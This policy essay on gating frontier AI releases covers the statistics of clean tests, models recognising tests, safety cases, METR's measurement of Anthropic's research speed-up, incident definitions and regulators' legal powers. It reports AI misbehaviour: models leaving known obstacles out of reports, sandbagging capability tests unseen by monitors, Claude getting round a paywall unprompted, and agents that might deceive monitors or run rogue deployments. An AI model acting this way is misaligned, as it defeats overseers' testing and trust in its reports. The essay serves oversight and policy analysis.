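In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale. OpenAI said it held Astra back because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November. The new version is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It is also the first model OpenAI has released at its High level for AI self-improvement.

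GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That seems very similar to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The new version may be much better than the one OpenAI withdrew, but without a published pass mark, customers can't tell how much better it had to be. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on release day, so independent experts who hadn't tested the model had no chance to object beforehand. A gate could require developers to publish the system card two weeks before release.

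OpenAI showed that a company can give up a release for reasons other than an obvious disaster. Anthropic has also put general release of new frontier models on hold until it is better at spotting misuse. But Google made four releases in about a month, and a company that holds back alone risks falling behind competitors that keep releasing.

### What a clean test can show

If a model misbehaves at a true rate of *p* per run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is

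(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault appears in 8 percent of runs, about the rate in the UK tests described earlier, a tester who does only 10 runs has about a 43 percent chance (0.92^10) of missing it.

The earlier rule that testers need about 3 ÷ *p* runs also gives the highest rate still plausible after *n* clean runs. At 95 percent confidence, that rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, or slightly less in very small tests.

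| Runs without a failure | Highest true rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3 percent | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 300 |

Astra's clean result on the Hugging Face test is convincing evidence that it misbehaves less often than Sol. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the chance of 10 clean runs in a row would be only about 1 in 700. But even 100 clean runs would be weak evidence that Astra almost never misbehaves.

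Rare faults can matter in products with many users. Transformer reports that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. A test of 100 such tasks would have a 78 percent chance of missing the problem, while a simulation of 54,000 tasks would show it about 135 times. Regulators should therefore prefer large simulations for ordinary misbehaviour and save human experts for the rare, catastrophic kind.

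Companies can also exploit chance by resubmitting a model. If a model must complete 100 test runs without a failure, one that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the company can make a trivial change after each failed attempt and try again, for up to 10 attempts in total, the chance of passing at least once rises to 39 percent. The regulator should therefore count earlier failures against a resubmitted model unless the company can show what it fixed.

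As with containment tests, a rule that allows no failures would punish thorough testing. A regulator would do better to set a tolerable failure rate and work out how many failures a model can have and still meet it. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a model with four or fewer failures in 10,000 runs meets it at 95 percent confidence. A model whose true rate was 2 in 10,000 would pass about 95 percent of the time.

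### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, or refused to answer, in about 13 percent of cases. A year later, Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it. These figures come from different tests, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but they're high enough to undermine the calculations.

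Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 41 of 100 runs as tests, only the other 59 are informative. If testers see no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, compared with 3 percent if all 100 runs were informative. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older tests 99.72 percent of the time. At that rate, only 28 of 10,000 runs would be informative, and the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 10 percent even if testers saw none.

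Models don't always reveal when they have noticed a test. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so Transformer suggests that it may be aware of tests more often than the measured rate shows. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra wrote down much less when testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI itself lists test awareness among the limits on what its alignment results show.

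Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is hiding bad intentions. Anthropic found and suppressed patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious situations. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even if that's right, customers would still get a less careful model than the testers saw.

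OpenAI makes tests more realistic with a method it calls deployment simulation, in which researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model answer instead. Digital Today reports that this sharply reduced GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested, and that OpenAI could predict the risk of most kinds of misbehaviour in actual use. The prediction was wrong by a factor of 10 or more in only one case. However, old conversations can't show what people will try once they have a stronger model.

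A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities and so score below the level that would block its release. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6.2 Astra to do this, its monitors failed to notice. Zvi suspects that Astra also underperformed deliberately in its biology tests, which would explain why the testers' results disagreed, but differences between the tasks they used could also explain it. The regulator should require testers to report the model's awareness of being tested alongside every result, and should ensure they have enough access to repeat Anthropic's experiment on each new model.

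### Safety cases

Tests only sample a model's behaviour, so the company also has to explain why the results support its conclusion. A safety case for a model like Astra might claim that customers can't use it to break into a hospital's computers. The company could argue that the model isn't capable of this, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would refuse. Astra's hacking results rule out the first argument, so the company would have to rely on the other two.

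Combining safeguards strengthens the safety argument only if they fail separately. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1 percent of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, one in 100 gets through. A company that claims the one in 10,000 figure has to show that the failures are unrelated, and a clever attacker will look for attacks that both safeguards miss.

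Westover criticises a version of this idea in which a company has to stop development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Even if a magic box could detect whether releasing a model would directly cause harm, he thinks blocking only dangerous releases would be a mistake. Thieves could steal the company's methods and build a dangerous model themselves. Other countries would also find a promise to stop later less credible than a slowdown now that requires sacrifice.

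Without the magic box, the problems get worse. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and might endorse dangerous work. They could also favour some companies over others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi similarly doubts that anyone could specify the risk reports in Amodei's proposal in a way that a determined company couldn't game.

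According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases and now demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model has to pass one safety review before staff can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. A safety case that covers training can also cover theft, so Westover's objection about stolen methods applies mainly to reviews that cover only release.

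Defenders of safety cases can also argue that the immaturity of the science supports their approach. If nobody can make a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, a strict auditor will block its release until somebody can. 80,000 Hours finds this the most attractive feature of checkpoints, because the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem takes to fix. Westover would reply that real auditors won't be that strict. Astra is some evidence for his view, since it was released even though an outside tester said its results showed little either way. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for the defenders, because OpenAI held back a valuable product under its own internal standards. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a company will hold back a model with a visible defect more readily than one whose safety is merely unproven.

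That seems to be a good reason to have someone else make the decision, and less of a reason to give up on safety cases. Westover himself wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development, but as a stopgap he prefers limits that don't depend on it, such as a six-month wait before new models can help with AI research. A regulator could use such a limit to control speed and still require a safety case before release.

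### Weights that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistaken release by adding a filter, banning a customer or switching the model off, as Anthropic did in June. If it publishes the weights instead, people will copy them onto their own machines. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies, and one surviving copy is enough to spread the model again.

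Once a model's weights can be downloaded, users can run it without the company's filters and monitoring. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo that with a little further training. A safety case for downloadable weights therefore can't rely on any of these protections. The company has to show that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, even after people have spent years retraining it and connecting it to better tools.

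Testers should try to remove the model's refusals, and should have at least as much computing power as a well-funded criminal group. The regulator could also require the company to offer the model only through its own servers for the first six months, so that users can find faults while the company can still fix them. This would delay academics and small businesses that need to run a model on their own machines, and for most models the wait would prove unnecessary.

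## Deciding that risk has risen: what to measure and which incidents count

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it after release, but someone first has to notice that it should. A regulator could look for four kinds of warning sign.

| Signal | What officials would measure | When it comes | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking | After training, usually before any harm | Test the model half-heartedly, or train it to underperform |
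| Speed of progress | Yearly gain in capability, compared with an earlier period | Months after the pace changes | Leave out internal models, or pick a convenient base period |
| State of safeguards | How often monitors miss bad behaviour, how long a shutdown takes, how hard the weights are to steal | At any time, if someone tests | Prepare for announced tests, or submit only the best safeguards |
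| Incidents | Unauthorised actions, including harmless ones | After the event, sometimes by weeks | Avoid looking, or call an incident a test error |

### Tests that wear out

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, stop being useful once models do too well on them. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a broad exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Scores can't go much above 93 percent without cheating, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. If a regulator planned to slow AI activities once a model scored 95 percent on MMLU, the rule would never take effect, however capable models became.

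Companies rely on weaker evidence when their tests become too easy for new models. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, and METR (2026) found that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and said Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion.

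METR's best-known measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has the same problem. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks that skilled people have timed. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the halfway point lies beyond the longest task, and its position depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that 12 hours was already close to the most METR could measure, because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. METR has called values above 16 hours unreliable. Having three people time each of 20 new 160-hour tasks would take 240 working weeks, or about five years of one person's work.

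The Epoch Capabilities Index should last longer because it combines many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts the model's score as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, one four units above scores 98 percent and one five units above scores 99 percent. Easy benchmarks therefore reveal almost nothing about strong models, but harder ones can replace them without breaking the scale. Officials can also compare two models that took different tests.

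A regulator could use the index to measure the speed of progress, but detecting a change would take months. Suppose the best score normally rises 15 points a year, the pace doubles, and any reading could be off by 3 points. After two months, the score is only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could be error. The gap takes about five months to reach 6 points, twice the possible error, and by then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in ten months.

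Trends can also differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, checked whether progress had accelerated on four measures of capability. On three, models that reason before answering improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI couldn't estimate a precise growth rate.

Pretraining perplexity, which OpenAI proposed in November as a basis for common limits, would give an earlier warning because engineers can forecast it before a run. But officials would need to measure it very precisely, because a small change can matter a great deal. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent on a typical guess, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics gave it only about 47 percent. Perplexity misses most of what reinforcement learning adds,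 so it seems useful for deciding whether to look closely at a planned training run, while the Epoch index seems useful for tracking what finished models can do.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure how fast a frontier company is improving its models. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Zvi writes that the data they could use included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, and records of how much code people and AI agents had written.

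METR's main public calculation compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025. The scores are from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
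| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation matters for any rule based on a ratio, because errors in earlier scores can distort the base rate. If models now gain 28 index points a year, that is double a base rate of 14 but only 1.6 times a base rate of 17.5. A regulator should set the base rate in advance, using data from several companies.

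Including unreleased models also changes the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores include three internal models that finished training between July and October. Without the newest ones, the estimate was about 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic gave in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). A regulator who relied on public models would therefore have noticed the acceleration later than Anthropic did, or not at all.

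METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, although Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested a larger training run as a likely reason for the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, so the increase would not yet count as a doubling under a rule that included only AI's contribution.

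Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the doubling might apply only to tasks that software or another model can grade, not to messier ones. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argues, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details would show others how to go faster. That's a fair reason to withhold them from competitors, but a poor one to withhold them from a regulator with a secure reading room. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how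 it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which a regulator would need to know before setting a research compute cap. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

### Why staff surveys can't replace this

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but the answers are hard to use. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's researchers said in February that Opus 4.6 had made them twice as productive at the median, and later reported an average of four times for Mythos. By October the figure was about 12 times for the strongest internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls.

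People misjudge how much AI speeds up even their own work. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, though they believed it had sped them up. When some of them took part again later, METR (2026) estimated that they took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The real gain could be much larger, because the later trial missed developers and tasks that AI may have helped most. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

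Individual gains also translate into smaller gains for the whole company. If engineering is half of a researcher's job and becomes 1.6 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.23 times as fast. Experiments still need chips, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold engineering speed-up produces an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2 times.

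Code is easier to count. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree. If a regulator set a threshold in lines of code, a company could stay below it by writing shorter programs.

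### The "sustained 2x" test

Anthropic's own early-warning test is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this less confidently. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

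In September, Anthropic again found that it had not met the test. Its system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi. Six weeks later, METR published its estimate of about two times. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

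METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate implies, very roughly, a 40 percent chance that benchmark scores are growing more than twice as fast as before. A company that must declare a doubling only when it is sure can therefore say "not yet" in good faith for many months. A better rule would specify the index, the base period, how many months count as "sustained", and how likely a doubling must be to justify action. Someone outside the company should then do the calculation.

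### Safeguards and incidents

Officials can test safeguards before any incident occurs. They could measure what share of planted misbehaviour the monitors catch, how long a shutdown takes, and whether a hired team can reach the weights. METR studied the most capable internal models at four companies and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge. The tests need to be frequent and unannounced because a good result can go out of date quickly, for example when one wrong setting opens a network connection.

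Incidents are more persuasive to the public, but the law has to say which ones count. A sensible list would include these:

- An agent gets into a system or network that it has no permission to use, whether or not it does damage.
- An agent tampers with logs, deceives a monitor or recruits other agents to do so.
- Staff can't stop an agent within the legal time limit.
- Someone steals model weights or gains access to the machines that hold them.
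- A released model gives a customer substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction.

If a barrier stops an agent's attempt, officials should count the attempt as a near miss and use it to measure the safeguards. They should also consider how severe each incident is. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude, unprompted, bypassed a paywall to get aggregate vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project. That incident should count because the model got round a barrier, but it hardly justifies as strong a response as the Hugging Face attack did.

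Officials also need to know the total number of runs in which incidents could have occurred. If a company has 10 incidents in a million runs and then 15 in three million, the count has risen by half but the rate per run has halved. The count is more useful for judging harm to outsiders, and the rate for judging whether safeguards are improving.

Punishing every report would discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching its old test runs, and a company that never searched would have had a cleaner record. The regulator could require only a repair when a company reports a harmless incident within three days, and suspend tool use if it discovers that the company hid one.

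### Agreeing on the threshold beforehand

IFP's plan to give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest automated research takes an if-then form. The government names the dangerous activities and sets the thresholds before any company reaches them.

People who disagree about the future can agree on a rule that takes effect only at a set threshold. Someone who doubts that AI will ever triple the pace of research gives up little by accepting restrictions that begin at that point. Such a rule might name "experiments that AI systems design and launch without a person's approval" as the activity and set the threshold at twice the 2024–25 pace for six months. Above that threshold, the company would have to move a fifth of its research compute to customers or published safety work.

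IFP asks how long policymakers would have to act if progress stays exponential. Under this example threshold, a regulator could respond almost a year late, because there is a five-month delay in measuring a doubling and it takes six more months to show that the doubling is sustained. IFP also wants to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. Anthropic is the only company whose speed METR has measured this closely, so a threshold applied today would penalise it for giving METR access. The threshold can't fairly apply to any frontier company until the measurement covers all of them.

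### Automatic triggers and official discretion

An automatic trigger imposes a restriction as soon as a measurement crosses a set threshold. Companies can plan for it, and a minister can't ignore it to help a favoured company that is about to sell shares. But officials have to choose the measurement before they know what a dangerous model will look like, and companies will adjust their behaviour to it. A trigger based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, would have been useless within a few years.

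Discretion lets officials weigh evidence nobody anticipated, such as a private warning from an engineer. It also lets them delay, because a restriction causes immediate, visible losses to prevent harm that is neither immediate nor visible. The opposite danger is that officials act quickly on a disputed finding without a written test, as the White House did in its June order against Fable.

Combining automatic thresholds with an official's judgment seems better than relying on either alone. Crossing a threshold could automatically start a restriction that lasts at least 30 days and continues until a named official lifts it and publishes the reasons. The same official could also order a restriction when no threshold had been crossed, but that order would expire after 30 days unless an independent panel agreed to extend it. If nobody acted, a restriction would therefore continue past 30 days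 only if a crossed threshold had started it.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI research is now fast enough to cause a disaster that a restriction would prevent. A false alarm, meaning an unnecessary restriction, costs $10 billion. The regulator has only a noisy estimate of the speed-up and must choose how high that estimate has to be before it imposes the restriction. The chances in this table are invented.

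| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm if there is no danger | Chance of missing a real danger | Expected cost if a miss costs $10 billion | If a miss costs $50 billion | If a miss costs $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 40 percent | 4 percent | $3.6 billion | $3.8 billion | **$5.6 billion** |
| 2 times | 10 percent | 30 percent | $1.2 billion | **$2.4 billion** | $15.9 billion |
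| 3 times | 1 percent | 80 percent | **$0.9 billion** | $4.1 billion | $40.1 billion |

With a threshold of 2 times and a miss that costs $50 billion, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.10 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 50 = $2.4 billion. The best threshold falls from 3 times when a miss costs the same as a false alarm to 1.5 times when it costs 50 times as much. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 would trigger only the 1.5 times threshold, the lowest of the three.

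As a general rule, a regulator should restrict an activity when the probability of danger exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed danger. If the two harms are equal, the regulator should act above 50 percent. If a missed danger does 50 times as much harm, it should act above about 2 percent, so waiting for proof would be a serious mistake.

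This argument depends on the restriction working. If it would prevent only a fifth of the $500 billion loss, the regulator should count $100 billion as the cost of a miss, and the best threshold goes back up to 2 times. A weak restriction doesn't justify an early trigger unless it is also cheap. Repeated checks also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 72 percent over a year if each monthly check has a 10 percent chance of one and errors are independent. The regulator should therefore set low thresholds for restrictions that companies could tolerate for long periods.

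### Which restriction each signal can justify

| Signal | Restriction it can justify | What it can't justify alone |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold for a dangerous capability | Stricter limits on its agents' access, a release gate, and approval for the company's next large training run | Limits on companies with much weaker models |
| Progress speeds up and stays fast | A longer waiting period, then a research compute cap | Withdrawing a model already on sale |
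| Safeguards fail a test | Less access for agents, or a delay to training if the weights are insecure, until a repair passes | A limit on every company, unless they share the flaw |
| A serious incident occurs | Immediate suspension of tool use for that model and others trained in the same way | A long halt to training before anyone knows the cause |

A general halt to frontier training should require at least two of these signals, most plausibly rapid progress and failing safeguards. If progress is fast but safeguards are improving too, a waiting period may give evaluators enough time. If safeguards fail while progress is slow, companies can probably repair them before a much stronger model arrives. When both happen, each month of training makes the repair harder, and a halt becomes much easier to justify despite its high cost.

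## Legal powers that exist and powers that would need new law

Almost no official today could lawfully order a halt to frontier training, even if progress were fast and safeguards were failing. Most existing powers apply only to models that people outside the company can already use.

| Authority | Training run | Use inside the company | Agents' access | Release | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
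| European Union | No express power | Mostly no | Can demand safeguards for a model on the market | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Probably months |
| US federal government | No clear power | Perhaps, where foreign staff have access | No general power | Export controls, as in June | At once |
| California, New York, Illinois | No | No, though California receives reports | No | No | Penalties follow later |
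| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations only | Emergency regulations only | Emergency regulations only | Emergency regulations only | Days, in theory |
| China | No specific rule | No specific rule | Can suspend a public service | Can require a review first, or suspend the service | Before launch, or quickly afterwards |

The American and British entries depend on stretching laws that legislators wrote for other purposes.

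### Europe can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the companies that make them. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the answers are inadequate or if it needs to investigate a risk to the whole EU, and the evaluation can include access to source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

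The company has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and it can challenge the fine afterwards in the EU's Court of Justice. These are good protections, but the Act sets no overall deadline for the process, so it suits a slow problem much better than a swarm of agents that is already out of control.

Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's July attack ran mainly on an internal research model, so the Commission would have struggled to justify intervening beforehand. A company must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. The Commission also interprets a provider's duties as covering a model's whole life, including pretraining, so a company that plans to sell in Europe has a reason to cooperate early. But a company could give up European sales and keep training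 elsewhere.

Officials also have to learn of a problem before they can use these powers. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. The definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a server and looks around may have caused none of these harms. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and it hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI wants officials to interpret the definition in light of its purpose and to give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

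### American states can mostly ask for information

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This last duty is unusual and valuable because it covers models the public hasn't seen. But officials can't order a company to stop if a summary alarms them. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

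A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which could happen months after the theft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with disclosure requirements, bringing the law much closer to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. Amodei lists it among the transparency measures Anthropic helped pass, and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law describes the three states'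 measures as having common requirements.

Two other Californian bills concern who checks AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state license private bodies to certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill, as drafted then, would let anyone stop a release, though the register would help a future regulator find qualified testers.

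Laws of this kind share a weakness that Khan identifies in OpenAI's blueprint. Each company writes its own safety framework and an auditor then checks whether the company followed it, so a company can make compliance easier by promising little.

*AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September, state lawmakers from California, Illinois and New York publicly called on developers to negotiate a shared pace of development with policymakers and accept independent verification. Companies can ignore this appeal.

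### How far Washington's emergency powers reach

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others and allocate materials, services and facilities. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require companies to report large training runs. Using the Act to halt a run would be much harder. Officials used it to ration steel, copper and aluminium during the Korean War, so a president could in principle try to direct chips away from training. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. Evidence that a model is dangerous would not establish those conditions.

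Courts can also act quickly against a president who exceeds the office's legal powers. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. In recent years the Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles questions of great economic importance, and whether to halt a trillion-dollar company's research would surely be one of them.

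Export controls are the stronger tool. The Commerce Department can require a licence at short notice and without a hearing, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court. The controls can apply when technology goes abroad or when a foreign citizen in the United States gets access to it. Because frontier companies sell worldwide and employ many foreign researchers, they can't easily block access for foreigners alone. An export order can therefore have nearly the same effect as a shutdown order, as it did for Fable and Mythos in June. The controls can affect trade just as quickly. Diario TI reports that new US rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia.

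But if American staff train a model in an American data centre and nobody abroad has access to it, there may be no export to control. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar limit. It allows the president to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it is poorly suited to restricting a model built in the United States.

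Restricting agents is harder still. Federal law makes it a crime to break into computers intentionally, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving intent if no one at the company meant the break-in to happen. In a civil case, a judge could order a company to stop. One lawsuit seeks such an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). But no statute forbids the work, so the judge would need to find it wrongful under other existing law.

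In October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's official term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on risks and the government's role, so the report should be due around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will also consider how officials could respond better to incidents under existing authorities. Clayton emphasized that "the risk of not being first is high".

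### Britain and China

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the world's most capable testing bodies, but it has no statutory power to block a model, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations against a threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They would have to show that existing laws are inadequate and that the regulations are proportionate. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days, and expire after 30 days even if it does, though ministers can make new ones. The government didn't use the Act even for the Covid pandemic, so using it against a training run that had not yet hurt anyone would be a bold step.

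China's rules are strongest at release. Under measures in force since August 2023, if a generative AI service offered to the public could influence public opinion, the company offering it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can order a company to correct or suspend a service. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover training or internal use. The Chinese state also has many informal ways to press a company to stop, but an outsider would find it very hard to predict when it would use them.

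### The testing centre and the Accord

The US Commerce Department's AI testing body depends on companies' consent to test their models. Formerly called CAISI, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May, before the name change, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. It described itself in the announcement as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models with their safeguards removed.

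CAISSI is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If it tested the 30 models a year in the earlier example, it would have about $333,000 for each and nothing left for research. It hired and fired one director within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think that closeness could bring the centre more money and influence, but it would also make it harder for a company to trust that a finding against it was made on technical grounds.

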